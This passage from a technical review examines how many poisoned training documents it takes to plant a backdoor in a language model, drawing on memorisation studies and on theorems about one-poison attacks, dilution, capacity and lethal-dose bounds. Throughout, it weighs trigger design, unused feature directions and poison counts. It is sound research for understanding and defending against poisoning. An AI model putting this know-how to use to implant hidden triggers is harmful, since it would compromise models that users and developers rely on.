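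Many of these cases may not be memorisation. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* examined rare sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce. Just over half followed a template, and others were number sequences or slight variants of more common text. For some sequences, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the text could already produce it, or something very close.

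The same paper tested single exposures by inserting a new text into the first batch of a 200-step run. With batches of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at best about 12 tokens of the text, or about 5 if its tokens were shuffled. For ordinary text, larger batches reduced the length the model could reproduce, and Pythia's own pretraining used batches of 1,024. Repetition increased memorisation, especially in larger models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised longer passages after 20 occurrences than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

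Facts may need less repetition than exact wording. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over stretches of 20,000 training steps and found that models learned 8% of those that appeared 1 to 10 times, while forgetting 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. These counts cover only one stretch of training, so a fact with a low count could also have appeared earlier. Still, there is no sign of a minimum number of repetitions for learning a fact, or of a number that guarantees it won't be forgotten.

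### Limited capacity

Repetition studies usually compare texts within one dataset, where the number of copies of a text and its share of the data rise together. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two by training models from scratch on invented biographies, each with about 48 bits of information such as a birth date and an employer. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Fewer exposures reduced how much the models learned, with no sign of a minimum number of exposures in that range.

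They then kept the 100 exposures but made seven eighths of the training text "junk", consisting of biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared less than once on average. The amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of up to 20. Even with 300 exposures, the amount stored was only a third of that stored after 100 exposures without junk. The number of exposures therefore doesn't determine on its own how much useful knowledge a model stores.

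But the effect depended on what the other data contained. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm, even though it still made up seven eighths of the text. When each useful biography began with a special token, the loss from the original junk shrank from 20-fold to twofold.

The special token may help explain why backdoors resist dilution better than facts do, since a trigger marks poisoned examples in a similar way. The analogy is imperfect because the token only identified useful text, whereas a trigger has to change the model's behaviour.

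Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixtures of experts, which the pretraining backdoor experiments didn't include. With 32 experts and 100 exposures to each fact, capacity per parameter was only 1.5 times lower than in a dense model, even though each token used less than a tenth of the parameters. If the same holds for backdoors, using a mixture of experts shouldn't greatly raise the number of poisoned documents needed.

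### Why a model might ignore rare facts entirely

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that limited capacity can produce a sharp minimum share. Suppose a model can store *M* bits and trains long enough to use them as well as possible. A share *r* of its data consists of equally common facts, and the rest is web text. Storing one bit about a fact reduces the error only when that fact comes up. If a fact comes up with probability *p* within the factual data, each stored bit reduces the average error over the whole mixture by

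*r* · *p*.

This saving is the same for the first fact and the last. Web text has diminishing returns, because a model learns its most useful patterns first. If the error on web text with *x* bits of storage is *C* + *A* · *x*^(−*α*), the next bit reduces the average error by

(1 − *r*) · *A* · *α* · *x*^(−*α*−1).

The best use of each bit is wherever it saves most, so a small model spends everything on web text. Facts become worth storing only once the saving from web text has dropped to *r* · *p*, which happens at the size

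*M*₀ = (*A α* (1 − *r*) / (*r p*))^(1/(*α*+1)).

Below *M*₀ the model stores no facts, even if it has room for all of them. Above *M*₀ it uses every extra bit of capacity for facts until it has stored them all. If the facts contain *H* bits in total, that takes a model of size *M*₀ + *H*. The change looks abrupt when *H* is small compared with *M*₀.

For a model of fixed size, the same condition gives a minimum frequency for each fact. When facts are a small part of the data, this minimum is proportional to *M*^(−(*α*+1)), so a larger model can learn rarer facts. The number of exposures doesn't appear in the formula because the argument assumes training has run long enough.

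The experiments fit this surprisingly well. Gu and colleagues trained 70-million-parameter models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero when they made up 25% or less of the training data, and began to climb steadily above 30%. At 20%, it was near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The prediction error also changed abruptly, so the jump wasn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

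Discarding training data could even improve accuracy. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a random 56% of 1.28 million biographies reached 39.8% accuracy over the full set, because each remaining biography appeared more often in training. When the model was trained on 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy fell back to near zero.

In a further experiment, the minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. The formula, using *α* = 0.283 from the error on web text, predicted an exponent of 1.28.

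Forgetting could also explain some of this, since a model has longer to forget a rarer fact between exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li's result with repetitive junk is evidence against forgetting that depends only on elapsed time, because the useful biographies were as far apart as they were with the harmful junk. However, a model soon learns repetitive text and then makes only small updates on it, so that text would also overwrite less of what the model has learned. The two explanations are hard to separate with these experiments.

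### Testing the allocation argument on backdoors

A minimum share is compatible with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found in their main pretraining runs. The dataset in those runs grew in proportion to the model, while under the allocation argument the minimum share falls slightly faster than the model grows. The required count should therefore decline slowly, as *M*^(−*α*). Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, it would fall to about 42% of its starting value with the predicted exponent, or 63% with the measured one. The checkpoints showed a drift in that direction, with the smallest model needing the most poison.

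The runs that varied the amount of data at a fixed model size are a better test, and the argument fails there. If a backdoor needed a minimum share of the training data, quadrupling the clean data would quadruple the number of poisoned documents required, but the backdoor began to appear at about the same number.

Too few exposures also seem a likelier cause of the failures at 100 documents than a shortage of capacity. When biographies made up 30% of the training data, each one accounted for about 0.0001% of the tokens, and a 70-million-parameter model could begin to learn it. A model with nearly nine times as many parameters failed to learn the gibberish backdoor when poison made up 0.0028% of the tokens, almost 30 times as much. The comparison is crude because a token of poison may affect learning more or less than a token of biography. But the smaller model had trained on each biography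 about 300 times, while the larger one had trained on only 100 poisoned documents.

### Dilution in the Hubble models

Results from the Hubble models conflict most directly with the backdoor results. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into both datasets, with between 1 and 256 copies of each. On nearly all tasks, the models trained on the larger dataset memorised the inserted text less well, and they conclude that frequency relative to the size of the dataset determines how well a model memorises something.

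The results show that dilution weakens memorisation, but they don't imply that five times as much text requires exactly five times as many copies. Comparing 64 copies in the larger dataset with 16 in the smaller would be a fair test, because the shares are nearly equal. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a likely mechanism for dilution, in which learning new facts overwrites earlier ones and affects rare facts most.

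The spacing between copies may explain much of the disagreement with Souly and colleagues. Sixteen copies of a passage are about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller Hubble dataset and 31 billion apart in the larger. In the backdoor runs that varied the amount of clean data at a fixed model size, the 250 poisoned documents were spaced at most about 320 million tokens apart. If forgetting matters mainly over billions of tokens, dilution could weaken memorisation of Hubble's passages but barely affect these backdoors. A backdoor might then also fade if its poisoned documents were as sparse as Hubble's passages, but nobody has tested this.

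The apparent minimum number of copies in Hubble depended on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, prediction error on inserted Wikipedia passages was measurably lower at 4 copies, but exact reproduction only became detectable at 16. On three of the test sets, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions.

### When one rare example is worth learning

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect no minimum number of examples. Real data contains many rare subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from an unusual angle, and a dataset of *n* examples will include only one member of some of them. Memorising that example's label noticeably reduces future errors if the subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of future inputs, but barely helps if it is far rarer. One example isn't enough to distinguish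 these cases, so a learner does best by memorising in both.

Feldman calculates how much a learner's error increases when it fails to fit examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, about 17% of the examples are of this kind. Each one the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its expected error, where *n* is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

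For backdoors, this would mean that one poisoned example can be worth learning, no matter how large the dataset is. But Feldman describes the best possible learner, and gradient descent may not behave like it. The theory also assumes that learning one example changes predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

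A poisoned example, unlike one of a rare bird, is also ambiguous. A harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer might belong to a rare group of triggered requests, or it might be an ordinary harmful request with the wrong answer. Feldman points out that memorising a mislabelled example can be harmful when the dataset has many correct examples of the same kind.

This ambiguity could create a threshold even for an ideal learner. Suppose the learner starts with odds of one in a million that a particular phrase changes the right answer, and 1% of ordinary examples are wrong by chance. Each poisoned example is 100 times as likely if the phrase matters as if it doesn't. Two examples raise the odds to 1 to 100, three make them even, and four raise them to 100 to 1. Clean examples without the phrase don't change these odds, so the threshold is a fixed number of poisoned examples, however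 much clean data there is. Real backdoors need many more examples, so if training works anything like this, it uses the evidence very inefficiently.

### How a backdoor differs from a memorised text

A model can learn a backdoor without memorising any of the poisoned examples. In the gibberish experiment, the model was trained on each of the 250 documents once, which is rarely enough to memorise a passage. But the pairing of the trigger with gibberish appeared 250 times. For a backdoor, what the poisoned examples have in common is the equivalent of a repeated text.

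Partial repetition can also matter for memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares sequences that were initially about equally easy for a model to learn. Whether the model memorised a sequence depended on how much of it also occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. This makes a count of distinct poisoned examples even less informative, since a model may learn a backdoor less well from a hundred examples that share a short passage than from a hundred that share a long one.

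A backdoor also has to work on inputs that weren't in the training data, which memorisation doesn't guarantee. The Hubble models improved on the test questions they had seen but mostly not on unseen questions from the same tests. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, they did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Varied examples can help, as when Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies and the models could answer new kinds of queries about the people. Yet paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, didn't teach a model to answer the originals.

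Varied examples could therefore raise the threshold for a backdoor, because they make it harder to learn by rote, or lower it, because they make the trigger the most consistent predictor of the behaviour. Studies of verbatim memorisation don't provide a direct way to estimate which effect is larger.

A backdoor also takes far less information to store than the biographies. Specifying a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 78 bits, and a fixed 20-token command takes another 312. The 320,000 biographies contain roughly 15 million bits. In the allocation argument, the benefit of storing each biography comes from a tiny share of the data, while every poisoned example adds to the benefit of storing the same few hundred bits. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites a result that a backdoor needs some memorisation capacity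 beyond what the main task uses, but a language model should rarely lack the capacity for a few hundred bits.

However, general rules can also require a minimum share of the training data. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points, with new numbers each time. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), small models failed to learn the correct method for comparing entities when the density of relevant examples was below a critical level. Among larger public models, those with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned it, but a 13-billion-parameter model did after about 1 trillion tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model did after 400 billion.

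These tasks require the model to learn a new calculation, whereas many backdoors connect a trigger to something the model can already do. This difference may explain why gibberish and language-switching backdoors resist dilution. It would also make it more plausible that a complex backdoor, such as the agent's hidden command, needs a minimum share of poisoned examples. The sweep by Pallakonda and colleagues doesn't rule out such a minimum, because the length of training varied with the amount of clean data.

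The table sets the memorisation results against the backdoor experiments. "Conflict" means that carrying the memorisation result over to backdoors gives the wrong answer.

| Memorisation result | Minimum? | Count or share? | Sharp change? | Backdoor observation | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text (Carlini and colleagues; Kandpal and colleagues) | No, but a few copies rarely suffice | Not separated | No, on average over texts | In some fine-tuning runs, ASR goes from low to high within a two- to fivefold range of counts | Yes, on sharpness |
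| Facts among junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | None seen from 100 exposures up | Both matter, but share much less with a marker | Not tested | Clean data without the trigger has little effect well above the threshold | No, if a trigger acts as a marker |
| Capacity allocation (Gu and colleagues) | Yes | Share, lower in larger models | Yes | Souly and colleagues found a similar count across a fourfold range of clean data at fixed model size | Yes, on share |
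| Dilution in Hubble (Wei and colleagues) | No, one copy can have an effect | Share | No | The same fourfold comparison | Yes, though Hubble's copies were much further apart |
| Long tail (Feldman) | No, one example can be worth learning | Count | Not addressed | 100 documents failed in pretraining, and the agent's backdoor failed below 750 examples | Yes, on the minimum |
| Rules such as slope calculation (Gu and colleagues) | Yes | Share | Yes | Pallakonda and colleagues found a minimum count for the agent's backdoor | Partly: both have a minimum, but the units differ |

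## Do mathematical theories of backdoors imply a minimum number?

Experiments on memorisation disagree about a minimum partly because they use different models, data and tests. A theorem applies only to a simplified model, but its assumptions are explicit. None of the published theorems discussed here sets a minimum number of poisoned examples for every kind of model, and one rules out such a minimum by proving that a single example can be enough.

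### One poisoned example

Thorsten Peinemann and colleagues prove this for linear models and some neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label by the sign of the total. The attacker chooses a random direction in the space of features and adds one example far out in that direction, with the label the attacker wants. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same example to the input as the trigger.

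Training minimises half the squared length of the weight vector plus *C* times the total error. An example counts as an error until its score is at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose there are *n* clean examples, each of length at most *R*, and the cosine of the angle between any of them and the poisoned example is at most *τ*. Until the poisoned example reaches a score of 1, it adds *Cr*² to its own score, where *r* is its length. The clean examples together can subtract at most *CnτRr*. The poisoned example therefore wins if *Cr*² − *CnτRr* is at least 1, or

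*r* ≥ ½ (*nτR* + √(*n*²*τ*²*R*² + 4/*C*)).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the clean examples, so *τ* is small. With 10,000 features, for example, the cosine stays below 0.05 for all of 10,000 clean examples with a probability above 99%. But *τ* is multiplied by *n*, so one poisoned example is enough only if its length grows with the dataset. If *C* and *R* are both 1, it has to be about 50 times as long as the longest clean example when there are 1,000 clean examples, and 500 times as long when there are 10,000.

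This growth disappears if the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data doesn't vary, such as a pixel that is always black. Then *τ* is zero, and any length above 1/√*C* is enough, whatever the size of the dataset.

The attacker needs to know only the size of the dataset, the maximum length of an example, the training method and its settings, and the range of the model's outputs. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned example assumed that the attacker could also see some of the training examples.

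Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven standard datasets, and one poisoned example was enough on each. The formula was conservative. On three of them, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one.

The theorem covers neural networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The networks must be very wide, stay close to their random starting weights throughout training and have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so a large enough trigger outweighs the rest of the input.

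### A regression with two features

A small example shows why an unused direction is vulnerable. A model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus *w*₁² + *w*₂². In the clean data, *x*₂ is always 0 and the correct answer is 3*x*₁. The attacker adds one example with *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 10 and an answer of 10.

The clean examples have no influence on *w*₂, because they multiply it by zero. Training therefore chooses the *w*₂ that minimises

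(10*w*₂ − 10)² + *w*₂².

The minimum is at *w*₂ = 100/101, or about 0.99. Adding 10 to *x*₂ therefore raises any prediction by about 9.9, however many clean examples there are. The poisoned example doesn't change *w*₁, so predictions on clean inputs stay the same.

Now suppose that *x*₂ varies slightly in the clean data, with a standard deviation of *s*, but has nothing to do with the answer. With *k* poisoned examples of length *r* and answer *b*, the weight becomes approximately

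*w*₂ = *krb* / (*kr*² + *ns*² + 1).

The term *ns*² comes from the clean data. Any weight on *x*₂ now adds noise to the *n* clean predictions, so training pushes that weight towards zero. The table gives *w*₂ for one poisoned example with *r* = *b* = 10.

| Clean examples | *x*₂ always 0 in clean data | *x*₂ varies with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
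| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The values in the middle column depend only on the number of poisoned examples, while those in the right-hand column also depend on their share of the training data, so a million clean examples almost erase the backdoor there. The attacker could restore the value to 0.50 with 100 poisoned examples, or with a single one whose length and answer are both ten times as large.

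Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derive the same trade-off for regression on random data with many features. When regularisation (the penalty on large weights) is negligible, the trigger shifts the model's average score by an amount proportional to

*α*²*θ* / (1 + *α*²*θ*),

where *α* is the strength of the trigger and *θ* is the poison share. The effect grows in a straight line at small shares and then levels off, so this theory contains no jump.

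Whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters can depend on how a developer writes the training objective. Peinemann and colleagues add up the errors, whereas Granziol and Flynn average them over the dataset before adding the penalty. With averaging and a fixed penalty, each poisoned example carries less weight against the penalty in a larger dataset, so adding clean data weakens the backdoor even in a direction the clean data doesn't use.

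### A sufficient number that ignores dataset size

The theory closest to the idea of a fixed count is older. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, consider a learner that chooses between two labels and always finds a classifier with no errors on the training data, poison included. They prove that an attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples on the order of

(VC + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

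Here *ε* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and *δ* is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the complexity of the available classifiers by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with *d* features, it is *d* + 1.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. The proof treats triggered inputs as a second learning task. A standard result in learning theory guarantees that a classifier with no errors on enough random examples of a task will rarely fail on new ones. As long as some available classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, adding clean data doesn't weaken this guarantee for triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned share of the training data can therefore shrink towards zero.

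With 1,000 features, a 10% failure rate and *δ* = 5%, the formula gives about 10,000 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. Yet the one-poison theorem shows that a single example can be enough for linear classifiers. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the attacker in the one-poison theorem chooses an unusually long example, whereas Manoj and Blum's attacker adds a trigger to randomly drawn ones. But the gap between 1 and 10,000 shows that a sufficient number is a poor guide to the number an attacker needs.

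For language models, the formula is even looser. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of weights, so the formula would put the number of poisoned documents in the billions. The number would also be about 22 times as high at 13 billion parameters as at 600 million. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough at both sizes. The theory fits their finding about the amount of clean data but doesn't explain the one about model size.

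Manoj and Blum prove a necessary condition on the model's capacity, but it doesn't set a minimum number of poisoned examples. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still being right on all normal data. If this capacity is zero, no backdoor can meet their definition of success. If it is *k*, an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once.

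Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the clean data lies in only some of the available dimensions. If there are *d* features and the clean data fills only *s* dimensions, the spare capacity is at least *d* − *s*. When the data fills the whole space, the spare capacity can be zero, because any shift of the boundary mislabels some normal inputs. This generalizes the earlier point about an unused direction.

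### Clean data, trigger and share together

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound the error of a poisoned model from above and below. Their upper bound on the error for triggered inputs has two parts. One is

(error on the poisoned data mixture) / *ρ*,

where *ρ* is the poison share. The other depends on how far the clean data extends in the direction of the trigger, and it vanishes if the clean data doesn't vary in that direction.

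The bound divides by *ρ* because all of the model's errors could fall on triggered inputs. If 1% of inputs are triggered and the average error over all inputs is 0.1%, the average error on triggered inputs is at most 10%. If only 0.01% are triggered, the upper limit rises to 1,000%, so the bound is no longer informative, but the backdoor may still work perfectly well.

This share-based bound can also turn into a count. Suppose the average error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as it does in settings like Manoj and Blum's, so that it equals *V*/*n* for some constant *V*. With *k* poisoned examples, *ρ* is *k*/*n*, and

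(*V*/*n*) / (*k*/*n*) = *V*/*k*.

The size of the dataset cancels out. Many learners improve more slowly than this. For one broad class of problems with *p* features, Wang, Kundu and colleagues give a typical rate of *n*^(−2/(*p*+2)). With ten features, each tenfold increase in data would require about 6.8 times as many poisoned examples to keep the bound constant. How fast the model learns from clean data can therefore determine whether the guarantee looks like a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset.

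They also find a threshold, but it is for the trigger's strength. For clean data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and a fixed poison share, the attack succeeds if the trigger's squared length is above some multiple of ln *n* and fails if it is below a smaller multiple. Success means that the error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error. Raising *n* from a thousand examples to a million doubles the squared length required. If the trigger points in a direction that the clean data doesn't use, any strength is enough.

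Wang, Kundu and colleagues write that the necessary condition on the share of poisoned examples "remains unclear". They conjecture that the smallest share that could work depends on the data and the learning algorithm, and give the example of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by a vote among the training examples most similar to it.

Suppose 15 examples vote on the label of a triggered input, the poisoned ones are always the most similar to it, and the nearest clean ones all have the other label. Seven poisoned examples then lose the vote by 7 to 8, while eight win it. Eight is therefore a hard minimum, at which the attack's success rate jumps from 0 to 100%, and adding more clean data doesn't change it. But this minimum comes entirely from the voting rule, so it grows if the developer lets more examples vote as the dataset grows.

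### When more poison weakens the trigger

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) extend Granziol and Flynn's theory to more realistic data and to other linear classifiers. They calculate the trigger alignment, the weight that the trained classifier gives to the trigger's direction. Their clean data consists of two Gaussian clusters, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples.

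For squared error, the alignment depends on the poison share *φ*, the strength *α* of the trigger in training, and two quantities that describe the clean data and the regularisation. Setting both of those to 1 for illustration gives

alignment = *φ*(3 − 2*φ*)*α* / (2 + *φ*(2 − *φ*)*α*²).

| Poison share | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.0136 | 0.0136 |
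| 1% | 0.0148 | 0.0747 | 0.0148 |
| 10% | 0.1279 | 0.1333 | 0.0147 |
| 30% | 0.2869 | 0.1358 | 0.0141 |

More poison steadily increases the alignment when the trigger is weak, but with a trigger of strength 100, the alignment peaks at a poison share of about 2.4% and then slowly declines. This is probably because each poisoned example is a normal example of one class with the trigger added and the label reversed, so the trigger has to outweigh the ordinary evidence for the original class. As poison accumulates, the classifier relies less on that evidence, so the trigger has less to outweigh.

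This reversal probably has little bearing on thresholds at low poison counts. In the formula, adding poison always strengthens the alignment when the poisoned share is small enough. Lower alignment also doesn't necessarily mean a lower ASR, because the ASR depends on the trigger's effect minus the effect of the ordinary evidence, and more poison weakens both.

The table also shows that a stronger training trigger can be worse for the attacker. At a 1% share, strength 10 gives about five times the alignment of strength 100. The two-feature regression behaves the same way because a very long poisoned example needs only a small weight to produce the right answer. Peinemann and colleagues avoid this by making the trigger just as large at test time. Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a road sign. They saw the same peak at an intermediate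 strength in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, so it isn't confined to linear models.

All these changes are smooth. Taken literally, the theory predicts that a fixed number of poisoned examples will be diluted as the dataset grows, because their share of the data and the alignment both fall towards zero.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that the largest number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is, up to a constant factor, the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs for the task. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn and the dataset has a million, the limit would be roughly 1,000 poisoned examples. The tolerable share of the dataset is therefore roughly one over the number of clean examples needed, so easier tasks can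 tolerate a larger share of poison.

They prove the rule for several simple problems. In one, each of *m* possible inputs has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. It needs about *m* examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. In a dataset of *N* examples, each input appears about *N*/*m* times, and an attacker who can replace all of an input's appearances controls the learner's answer for that input.

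The attacker in the conjecture is very strong. It knows the distribution of the clean data, can remove examples as well as add them, and targets only a single test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that considering a single target overestimates the power of attacks on many inputs at once, because one set of poisoned examples may not work for all of them. This objection is weaker for backdoors, because all the targeted inputs share the trigger.

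The conjecture that the number grows with the dataset is compatible with the finding that 250 documents are enough at every size, because the conjecture describes the best defence, while language-model developers normally train one model on everything. As an example of a strong defence, Wang, Levine and Feizi split the data into, say, 1,000 parts, train a separate model on each and take a vote among their answers. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one model. If 80% of the models give the correct answer and 20% give its closest rival, no attack with fewer than 300 poisoned examples can change the result. With ten times as much data and ten times as many models, the figure rises to 3,000.

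Some training methods guarantee that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples that rises with the size of the dataset, so the number needed is not constant for every training method. Applying one such method to language models, however, would mean training a thousand much weaker models.

### Proving that fewer examples fail

Most of these theorems give sufficient conditions, showing that an attack with a certain amount of poison will work. To establish a minimum, a theorem must show that every attack with less poison fails, including attacks nobody has thought of. This is much harder to prove and usually requires restricting how the model trains.

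Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a minimum of this kind. Differentially private training adds random noise so that changing one training example can't change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^*ε*, where *ε* is now a privacy setting. Changing *k* examples can therefore raise the expected ASR at most by a factor of e^(*kε*). Raising it from 0.1% to 50%, a factor of 500, takes at least ln(500)/*ε* examples. That is 63 examples for *ε* = 0.1 and 7 for *ε* = 1, whatever the size of the dataset.

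This sets a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the ASR still doesn't jump at that number. At *ε* = 0.1, each poisoned example can raise the ASR by up to about 10.5% of its current value. Ordinary language model training doesn't satisfy the privacy condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

| Result | Necessary or sufficient? | Count or share? | Jump or smooth change? |
|---|---|---|---|
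| Peinemann and colleagues | Sufficient, if the example is long enough | Count of one | Not addressed, but smooth in the two-feature regression |
| Manoj and Blum | Sufficient; some spare capacity is also necessary | Count, rising with model complexity | The guaranteed error falls smoothly |
| Wang, Kundu and colleagues | Sufficient share; necessary trigger strength for Gaussian data | Share | Smooth in the share |
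| Granziol and Flynn; Flynn and colleagues | Neither, since they predict the outcome at each share | Share | Smooth |
| Wang, Levine and Feizi | Sufficient against any defence (partly conjecture) | Share | Not addressed |
| Ma and colleagues | Necessary under differential privacy | Count | Smooth limit on the ASR |

### From the theorems to language models

The one-poison theorem relies on the attacker being able to make an example's vector as long as necessary. This isn't possible with text, because a language model looks up each token in its own table of vectors, so the attacker can choose the tokens but not the length of their vectors. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also rescale their internal signals at every layer, which removes much of the advantage of a very long vector.

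The idea of an unused direction applies better to language models, because a trigger that never occurs in the clean text resembles the feature that is always zero. The resemblance is only partial, because the pieces of the trigger occur elsewhere and a language model's features, unlike those in the linear theories, change during training.

The theorems also mostly describe the end point of training, when the model has found the best weights for its data, whereas a language model in pretraining usually trains on each document only once. The two-feature regression shows the difference when it learns in small steps. With a hundred clean examples, one poisoned example, a learning rate of 0.0001 and the whole dataset in every batch, the first step raises *w*₂ from 0 to only 0.02. Reaching 90% of the final value takes 113 steps, so the model has to train on the same poisoned example 113 times.
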